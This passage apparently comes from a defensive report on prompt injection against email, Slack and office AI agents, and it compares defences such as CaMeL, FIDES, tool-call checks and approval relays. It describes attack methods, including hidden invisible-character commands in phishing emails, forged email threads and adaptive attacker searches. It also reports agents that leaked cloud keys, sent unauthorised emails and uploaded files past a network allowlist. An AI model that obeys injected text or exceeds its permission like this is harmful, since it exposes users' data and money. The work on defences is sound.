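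Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details on 11 June. Nobody has reported an attack on a real customer. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both ratings reflect the important fact that the attacker needed no privileges.

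Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection used to take data out of an AI product in commercial use. Copilot had a similar flaw earlier. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher showed in February 2024 that an email containing injected instructions could make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data was sent only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

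A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer and company network might have no record of the request. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no known victims.

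An allowlist on what Copilot reads would have stopped the EchoLeak email. Microsoft reportedly added a similar option that keeps Copilot from using outside emails in some circumstances, though Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot may then miss relevant information. Forwarding could also undermine such a rule. If a colleague forwards an outsider's email, the new message has an internal sender, so a filter based on the sender would let it through.

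### Hidden instructions in real phishing emails

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations by researchers. In October 2026 two email security companies described criminals trying something similar.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda analysed a phishing email aimed at both a person and an AI assistant. The visible text was meant to get the person to open a password-protected attachment. Hidden text was meant to make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so that someone who had overlooked the email would go back and open it.

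The email showed the same mailbox in its From and To lines, like much of the forged internal mail described earlier. It came from a public-sector domain with a good reputation. Barracuda also gave the example of an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false "priority action" to its summary, changing the supplier's payment details.

Sublime Security observed a campaign on 22 October that went further by trying to make the agent act. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails to financial controllers with invoices for about $88,000. The emails posed as messages from the chief executive or a co-founder, included a fake earlier email thread, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Invisible characters spelled out an instruction to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target's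 own company.

An agent with access to a controller's mailbox might forward invoices to accounts many times a day. A forwarded invoice would come from the controller's address, which would make it more convincing. A rule that stops the agent from writing to outsiders would not prevent this, because the accounts team's address is internal.

| Evidence | What the hidden text was for | Did it work on an agent? |
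|---|---|---|
| Barracuda's campaign | Making a summary present the email as legitimate or urgent | No success reported, and no figure for the campaign's size |
| Sublime's campaign | Making an agent forward a fraudulent invoice | No success reported in the campaign |
| Sublime's own tests on several models | The same email | Mixed: some models never mentioned the text, some put it in the summary, and some recognised an injection |

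These campaigns therefore prove only that criminals are trying to give orders to email agents. In describing the tests, Trent doesn't mention any model forwarding the email. A model that never mentioned the hidden text may have ignored it, or may not have received it because of how the software prepared the message.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence that the order failed. If it had worked, the company would have seen an invoice from a colleague, and an investigator would probably have put the loss down to ordinary fraud. These attackers also didn't try very hard. OpenClaw cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them.

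Agents are also a recent target. As late as June 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the injections Sublime had seen in real emails were meant to fool AI security tools into passing a message as harmless. Such an injection can help a phishing email reach Dana, but it isn't written to command her agent.

Counts of hidden text can also mislead because invisible characters have other uses. Microsoft (2026) searched email for these characters to find injections. Its first search matched the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft refined the search, matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026, but the emails turned out to be financial phishing that used the characters to get past filters rather than to target AI agents.

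### Would cleaning the text or checking the sender have helped?

Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before an AI system reads an email. This takes little work and would have disrupted the command in Sublime's campaign. It would also have removed the white text from Dana's invoice, if the software recognised it as hidden.

Removing invisible characters does nothing about text that anyone can see. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* that an invented email exchange was enough to mislead a summariser. The EchoLeak email was also worded as a normal request. Without their invisible characters, Sublime's emails would still have contained a false conversation in which the boss appeared to want the invoice paid.

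A sender allowlist on the agent's own mailbox would have dropped Sublime's emails, many of which came from addresses that had never written to the company before. But the attackers wrote to financial controllers, whose job includes forwarding invoices to whoever processes them. If an agent now does that processing, the controller is certainly on its allowlist. When the controller forwards the attacker's email with a note saying "please deal with this", the allowlist lets it through because it now comes from an approved sender.

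### Agents that a whole channel shares

So far we have considered an agent with one owner who passes on other people's text. Some agents now belong to a group, which makes it harder to say whose words count as instructions.

Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent that works inside Slack, on 23 June 2026. Members of a channel type @Claude to give it a job, and it may work for hours or days while they follow along in the thread. According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), the agent works through the sender's own Claude account and connections in a direct message. In a shared channel, it uses the same credentials for everyone, which an administrator has chosen for that channel or workspace.

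By default, anyone in a channel that has Claude Tag can give it orders, so the channel's membership is the allowlist, as it is for an open OpenClaw group. Anthropic provides a setting that limits this to people in the company's Claude organisation. It also warns that credentials attached to a public channel are available to anyone who joins.

Claude Tag can reply without being asked, both in threads it has already joined and to other channel messages when it judges that a reply is warranted, according to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*. For Dana's Telegram bot, software can check the one message that starts the work, but in a busy thread the work may grow out of a conversation. For example, a support worker pastes in a customer's complaint, an engineer suggests a cause, and a third person asks Claude to fix it. Claude needs all of these messages to do the job, including the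 words of a customer who has never had a Slack account in that workspace.

Companies can require people to log in to Claude and can restrict its use by role. People who don't qualify can't start a session, and Claude Tag treats their messages in existing threads as untrusted. OpenClaw's filter is stricter and removes an unlisted person's messages altogether. With Claude Tag, the agent can presumably still use the facts in an untrusted message, but more depends on how the model handles it. Neither method covers the customer's complaint, because the support worker who pasted it is a qualified user.

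The shared credentials can limit the damage. If an administrator gives an engineering channel access only to certain code, a hostile line in that channel can't make the agent open the finance records, even if the person who pasted it could open them. But a junior employee who pastes a stranger's email into a channel with broad access exposes everything the agent can reach there, including systems the employee couldn't open alone.

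Tenable advises companies to give each channel only the connections its work requires, keep powerful connections in private channels, and review membership and credentials together. Anthropic has said it will add checks on the individual user and a way for users to approve a single sensitive action when it comes up. A check on the user would not identify who wrote pasted text. An approval step might still catch the resulting action if the person approving it looks at what the agent is about to do.

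### Could Dana ban forwards and attachments?

A stricter gate could accept only short messages that Dana types herself, and refuse anything with an attachment, a link or the usual signs of a forward. This would be a good rule for an agent that starts backups or turns on the heating, because such an agent never needs to read a stranger's words.

Most office work is different:

| Job | Outsiders' words that the agent needs | What Dana would do under the ban |
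|---|---|---|
| Start a backup | None | The same as before |
| Pay an invoice | Amount, reference and bank details | Type them in |
| Arrange a meeting | The invitation and everyone's replies | Copy out the possible times |
| Answer a customer | The customer's question | Put the question in her own words |
| Fix a reported bug | The steps that cause it and the error log | Rewrite the report |
| Summarise a contract | All of it | Read the contract |

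Retyping does offer some protection. Dana can only type what she has seen, so hidden text never gets through, and she may notice a strange request as she types. But she also ends up doing much of the agent's work.

The ban would also be hard to enforce. Software can detect an attachment or a link, but a forwarded email becomes ordinary text once Dana pastes it into a message and deletes the header lines, as she probably would on a busy day. The ban also covers only what she sends. If her agent can open her inbox, her calendar or a shared folder, outsiders' text will reach it there, so she would have to take away those tools too.

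Dana might accept the ban for a channel used only for payments, where typing an amount and a payee takes a few seconds. But it wouldn't work for the forty-page lease she wanted the agent to read.

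## What must be added to the allowlist?

Dana wants her agent to read the lease, so the landlord's words have to reach a model that also follows her instructions. Once they do, the sender allowlist can't help. Other defences are meant to stop the model from following commands in the lease, or to limit the harm if it does. Some also help when a thief is using Dana's account.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

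In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy". They trained a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text that comes back from tools. If Dana's agent opens an email that contains an instruction, that instruction has the lowest rank and the model should ignore it.

A single injection attempt now rarely gets past a well-trained model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that grew out of a public competition with 1.8 million attacks, according to Zhao and colleagues. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker. A hundred independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, so the number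 of attempts alone could explain the rise. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may do better.

Published defences have done much worse against attackers who study them first. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, including some designed to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model. In one method, a language model proposes wordings, software scores how close each came to working, and the search keeps and alters the best. The table shows how this method did against the defences designed for prompt injection.

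| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
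| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request, and flags tool calls that it repeats | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

A fixed set of attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and against the first two defences at rates as low as 1%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. They compared the automated search with the human attackers on a selection of cases. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every case.

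These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the result of each attempt. Someone emailing Dana's agent usually can't see those results. But OpenClaw is free and anyone can pay to use the same model, so an attacker could practise on a private copy and send Dana only the version that worked.

Training can also make a model's judgment worse. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained using the MetaSecAlign method. The user asked only for a task such as a summary of the inbox, but an email in the inbox invited a reply or claimed that the assistant already had permission to send one. The original model sent an unauthorised reply in 50% to 54% of cases, and the trained version in 85% to 88%. On an older set of cruder injections, neither model sent anything, but the original warned the user about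 90% of them and the trained version about only 55%. The trained version may have done worse on the newer emails because it had learned to resist a style of wording that they didn't use.

Ranking by source helps least when Dana passes on the text herself, because the agent then gives the attacker's words her rank. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested this by emailing a colleague a ready-made prompt and asking them to run it. The colleague pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the login keys for a cloud service and send them to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the keys 24 times.

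The 96% figure comes from one prompt, so it isn't a general rate for forwarded text. The result is still serious because the prompt came from the person the agent was supposed to obey, and Anthropic's other model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a planning model writes a program from the user's request, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

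Suppose Dana attaches the supplier's invoice to a message that reads "enter the amount and due date of this invoice in my accounts".

1. The planning model receives Dana's sentence and a list of tools, but not the invoice.
2. It writes a short program that opens the attachment, extracts an amount and a date, and adds them to her accounts.
3. Software runs the program and gives the invoice to the quarantined model.
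4. The quarantined model reads everything, including the hidden line asking for the client contracts, and returns an amount and a date.
5. The software records that both values came from the supplier, and checks its security policies before passing them to the accounts tool.

The program has no step that sends files. However persuasive the hidden line is, it can't add one, because the planning model never reads it.

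The supplier can still provide false data. If Dana had asked the agent to pay the invoice, the program would include a payment, and the account number would come from the supplier's text. A policy could restrict payments to accounts she has saved, but someone has to write it. Without one, CaMeL has the same weakness as the ClawSafety agent that refused planted commands but repeated a planted falsehood.

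Her actual note, "please deal with this", is harder to plan for because the planning model has no information about what "this" is. It can write a program with several branches, such as recording an invoice or adding a meeting to the calendar, and the supplier's text can determine which branch runs. If handling the email requires something the program doesn't cover, the agent has to stop.

CaMeL also trusts the user's entire request. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists this among CaMeL's limits, along with its need for correct policies and the risk that several permitted steps together cause a leak. If Dana forwards the invoice in the body of an email, the planning model may receive her note and the hidden line as a single trusted request, so other software has to separate them first.

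This design can make an agent much less useful. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that can require an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. CaMeL stopped all 560 attacks, but it completed none of the 60 tasks that contained no attack. An undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 27 of those 60 tasks, but half the attacks on it succeeded.

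GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the newer Qwen3.5-35B. The researchers ran CaMeL themselves to compare it with their own defence, and its developers might have got better results. Even so, AgentDyn's tasks resemble "please deal with this", and a plan written before reading the email suits such tasks poorly.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives an agent more freedom to read data before deciding what to do. FIDES attaches a provenance label to everything the agent handles. Software outside the model keeps these labels, which record who wrote each piece of text or data. In its simplest form, a provenance label records only whether the source is trusted. A second label lists who may read the data.

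When the agent combines two pieces of data, the software combines their labels. With ⊔ for "combined with", the rules are

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Dana, Tom} ⊔ {Dana, Priya} = {Dana}.

A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. For example, if Dana and Tom may read one document, and Dana and Priya may read another, only Dana may read a summary of both.

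The software checks these labels before each tool call. One policy permits an important action, such as a payment, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision. Another permits the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If Dana's agent reads the hidden line and tries to send the contracts to an outside address, the call breaks both policies.

FIDES can also keep the supplier's text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model read the variable if necessary, but doing so restricts what the agent may do afterwards. If Dana writes "add a meeting to my calendar if the supplier wants one", the planning model can instead ask a quarantined model whether the supplier wants a meeting and receive only a yes or no. That answer is too short to contain an injected command, though a dishonest supplier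 could still get a false meeting into her calendar.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let through 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

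| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, much as Dana does when she forwards an invoice. The policies block these tasks by design. Other failures occurred because the model handled variables poorly, and using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's result in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

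The perfect security result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but Dana's software has to choose labels without knowing where an attack will appear. The researchers note that DMARC could help establish which sender addresses to trust. Dana's email gate could therefore pass on the result of its sender check as a label. It would have to label the supplier's forwarded words separately, or the hidden line would be trusted as if she had written it.

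In a later design called Prudentia, the planning model knows the policies and can take them into account when it plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking a person for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia finished 59.1% and FIDES 50.1%. An agent without labels, which had to ask before every important action, finished 24.3%. Labels can therefore save Dana some interruptions, since the software has to ask only about actions it can't clear.

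### Text that gains trust on the way

Agents have to preserve labels when they pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, another read a database and the third sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but somebody had planted a command in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

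The first two agents safely treated the planted order as data. The coordinator then told the messaging agent, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and included the summary in the same message. The messaging agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. It sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outsider.

Dana makes the same mistake when she forwards the invoice, because she puts untrusted text inside a trusted request. The researchers' remedy is to give the receiving agent separate fields for instructions and data, and to let its planning model read only the instructions. Dana's app could put her note in the instruction field and the supplier's email in the data field. But if she pasted the email into her note, the planning model would read the hidden line too.

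On the team's benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% when the separate fields were added. The fields lowered the average success rate only slightly, but they close a gap that an attacker could target. They also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly with the strongest models.

### Checks before each tool call

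Another approach lets the model read the text, then checks what the model tries to do next. Zhao and colleagues built a defence of this kind for OpenClaw and tested it on LivePI. Its first layer searches incoming text for phrases typical of injections. The second examines each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

The second layer checks which tool the agent is calling, details of the call such as the file and the recipient, and what the agent has already done in the session. For example, if the agent has opened a secret file, a later attempt to send a message needs review. If a call matches several rules, the strictest one applies.

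If the hidden line led Dana's agent to try to email the contracts, a rule about sharing files with outsiders would stop the call. The rule doesn't depend on who wrote the order, so it would also stop a thief using her Telegram account. For the same reason, it would interrupt Dana when she tried to send a contract to a client.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence cut the attack success rate from 27.2% to 0%. The agent also made 899 tool calls across 123 harmless tasks. The software sent 8 of those calls for review and blocked 1.

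These figures probably overstate how well the defence would work elsewhere. The team wrote seven of the rules for this test, and they cover what the attacks targeted, including wallet files, firewall settings and email. For the 0% figure, the team also counted an attack as stopped if the software sent it to a person, who might have approved it.

The low number of interruptions is also uncertain, because the rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the harmless tasks. One rule normally requires review whenever an agent reads, searches or sends email, so an agent that worked in Dana's inbox all day would ask her about far more than 1% of its calls.

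A defence tuned to known attacks can also fail against new ones. Wang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the software around an agent, keeping versions that were safer and still did their work. Their best version with GPT-4o-mini cut the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 50.4% to 3.0% and completed 28 of the 60 harmless tasks, one more than the undefended agent. The team also searched for new attacks on the improved versions and found 82 that left the user's task intact. Of these, 43 worked against all four versions they were tested on.

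A model can do the checking instead of fixed rules. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses one to decide which commands may run without the user's approval. According to Anthropic, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Those actions came from an overeager agent, so the miss rate doesn't measure how well the checker would resist an attacker trying to fool it.

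### Asking Dana first

When software can't tell whether an action is safe, it can ask Dana. She may be away from her computer, so Claude Code lets some channels relay the question to her phone. Anthropic describes the procedure, which would work like this on Telegram:

1. The agent tries to use a tool that needs approval. Claude Code opens a dialog on Dana's computer and creates a five-letter ID for the request.
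2. The Telegram plugin sends Dana a description of the action and the ID.
3. She replies "yes" or "no", followed by the ID.
4. The plugin passes her answer to Claude Code, which applies it if the ID matches an open request.

The dialog on the computer stays open too, and the first answer counts. A "yes" covers only that one use of the tool.

The ID shows which question a reply belongs to, but not who is replying, because the plugin sends the ID to the same chat account that gives the agent its orders. A thief in Dana's Telegram account can order the agent to send the client contracts, receive the request for approval and answer "yes". Dana may see the exchange on her own phone, but probably too late. Anthropic warns developers to offer the relay only on channels that check the sender, since anyone who can reply through the channel can approve the agent's actions. A sender check wouldn't stop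 this thief, who is using an approved account.

Approval protects Dana from account takeover only if it requires something the thief doesn't have. She could leave the relay off and approve actions at her computer, or approve them in the separate app that signs her commands.

She also has to pay attention to what she approves. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but it also found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. When it put the agent in a sandbox where routine work needed no approval, requests fell by 84%.

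The request must show Dana enough to judge it. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code relayed only a 200-character preview of a command, so the preview on her phone could leave out a harmful ending. It now relays up to 3,500 characters of each field and shows the beginning and end of longer ones.

Even a complete preview may not be enough. Dana can easily see that something is wrong with "send the client contracts to an unknown address", but if the agent asks to pay £1,240 to an account, she has to know or look up whether it belongs to the supplier.

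Prudentia can prompt Dana to approve a source instead of each action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks. If the user approves the email, Prudentia relabels it as trusted, and the agent can do all ten without further approval.

This shortcut would be dangerous with the invoice, because Dana would endorse the text she could see and the software would relabel the hidden line too. She could approve the individual actions instead, or the software could show her exactly the text the model will receive, including anything hidden.

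### Limiting what one agent can reach

All of these checks can fail, so Dana should also limit the damage a misled agent can do. Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, offers a simple test. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these without human supervision:

- contact with text from untrusted sources
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world.

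Dana's agent reads suppliers' emails, can open her clients' contracts and can send mail, so it has all three. If it couldn't open the contracts while working on an invoice, the hidden line couldn't make it leak them. Even under this rule, an agent with no private data could still pay a false invoice.

OpenClaw recommends having a "reader" agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, summarise the untrusted text and pass the summary to the main agent. But the summary may repeat the hidden command, and the main agent may trust it more because it came from another of Dana's agents. It would be safer for the reader agent to return only fixed fields, such as an amount and a date.

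OpenClaw's default settings don't enforce this division. Agents can message one another unless the operator restricts them, and the sandbox is off until the operator enables it.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, applies stricter limits. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user chooses. The user can make a folder read-only or block deletions in it. Login details are kept outside the virtual machine, so code running there can't steal them. If Dana gave Cowork only the folder of invoices, the hidden line couldn't make that code open contracts stored elsewhere on her computer. Any outside services she connected to the agent would need their own limits.

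Network limits can be harder to get right. Cowork's virtual machine needs to contact Anthropic's service to work, so Anthropic allowed that connection. An outside researcher planted a file containing hidden instructions and an access key for an attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The transfer passed the network check because Anthropic's service was on the list of allowed destinations.

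Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the virtual machine's own access token. It also concluded that approving a domain means approving everything a program can do at that domain. Similarly, approving a sender means approving everything that sender can do, unless other software sets limits.

Models don't reliably enforce those limits. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 300 scenarios in which a user let another person request certain actions, and that person then asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 carried out 30% to 36% of the unpermitted requests. The rates fell to between 7% and 25% after the agents saw a history of permitted requests. This is another reason for Dana to have software decide which tools each approved person can use.

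### Could any defence be complete?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without blocking some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which the right way to handle information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and what authorizes the transfer. They apply the same factors to an agent's actions. An attacker can lie about one of them, and the agent may have no way to check.

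Take the line in the invoice email saying that the supplier has changed banks. In one case it is true. In another, a thief in the supplier's mailbox wrote exactly the same words. If the agent has the same information in both cases, it must pay the new account with the same probability, p, in both. Then

chance of paying the thief + chance of refusing the real supplier = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two chances is therefore 50% or more. An agent that never pays a new account is safe from this fraud, but it also refuses to pay every supplier that really has changed banks.

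The proof is sound, but it applies equally to a person who has only the email to go on. It also requires the two cases to look identical. If Dana calls the supplier on a number she already has, she can usually tell the two cases apart, and the result no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that some systems may have no such pairs. They predict, but don't prove, that the problem will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

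The equation also leaves out how much harm each mistake does. Delaying a genuine payment for a day is usually a nuisance, but money sent to a thief may be gone for good. Dana can reasonably have the agent refuse to pay any new account until she has checked it. She might also forbid it to send client contracts to new addresses, and handle the occasional genuine request herself.

The paper's main experiment seems more alarming. The researchers gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a task that didn't authorise it to send anything. A second copy of the model, which knew the assistant's standing instructions, wrote emails to make the assistant reply anyway and revised them after each failure. This attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best emails also worked unchanged on three other models 63% to 93% of the time.

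However, the assistant's standing instructions told it to send email whenever it judged this appropriate, and the attack counted as successful once the assistant sent an email. Persuading an assistant to acknowledge a message is probably easier than persuading it to hand over contracts. The most common trick was to include a forged earlier message that appeared to give the user's permission. A provenance label would defeat that trick by marking the forged message as part of an outsider's email, whatever name appeared on it, but it wouldn't show whether the supplier had really changed banks.

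Some errors occur without an attacker. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email and asked for an internal job, which the user had authorised, and a message to the outsider, which the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Dana should give her agent that instruction, and have software enforce it in case a hostile email causes the model to ignore it.

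### Which defence covers which condition?

The table shows what each defence does when one of the three conditions for obeying Dana fails.

| Defence | The message came from another account | A thief controls Dana's account | Dana passes on someone else's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender allowlist | Stops it, if the software identifies the sender correctly | No protection | No protection |
| Signed commands | Stop it | Stop a thief who doesn't have her signing key | No protection |
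| Training to rank sources | Little help if the message has the user's rank | No protection | Helps if the text arrives as data, but determined attackers can get past it |
| CaMeL or FIDES | Needs a sender check to decide whose request to trust | No protection from an order that Dana herself could give | Stops injected commands if software separates the text from her note, but not false data |
| Checks before tool calls | Stop actions that the rules cover | Stop actions that the rules cover | Stop actions that the rules cover |
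| Approval through the same chat account | Helps, if Dana notices the problem | No protection | Helps, if Dana notices the problem |
| Approval on a separate device | Helps, if Dana notices the problem | Helps, unless the thief has that device too | Helps, if Dana notices the problem |
| Limits on access | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage, if the thief can't change the limits | Reduce the damage |
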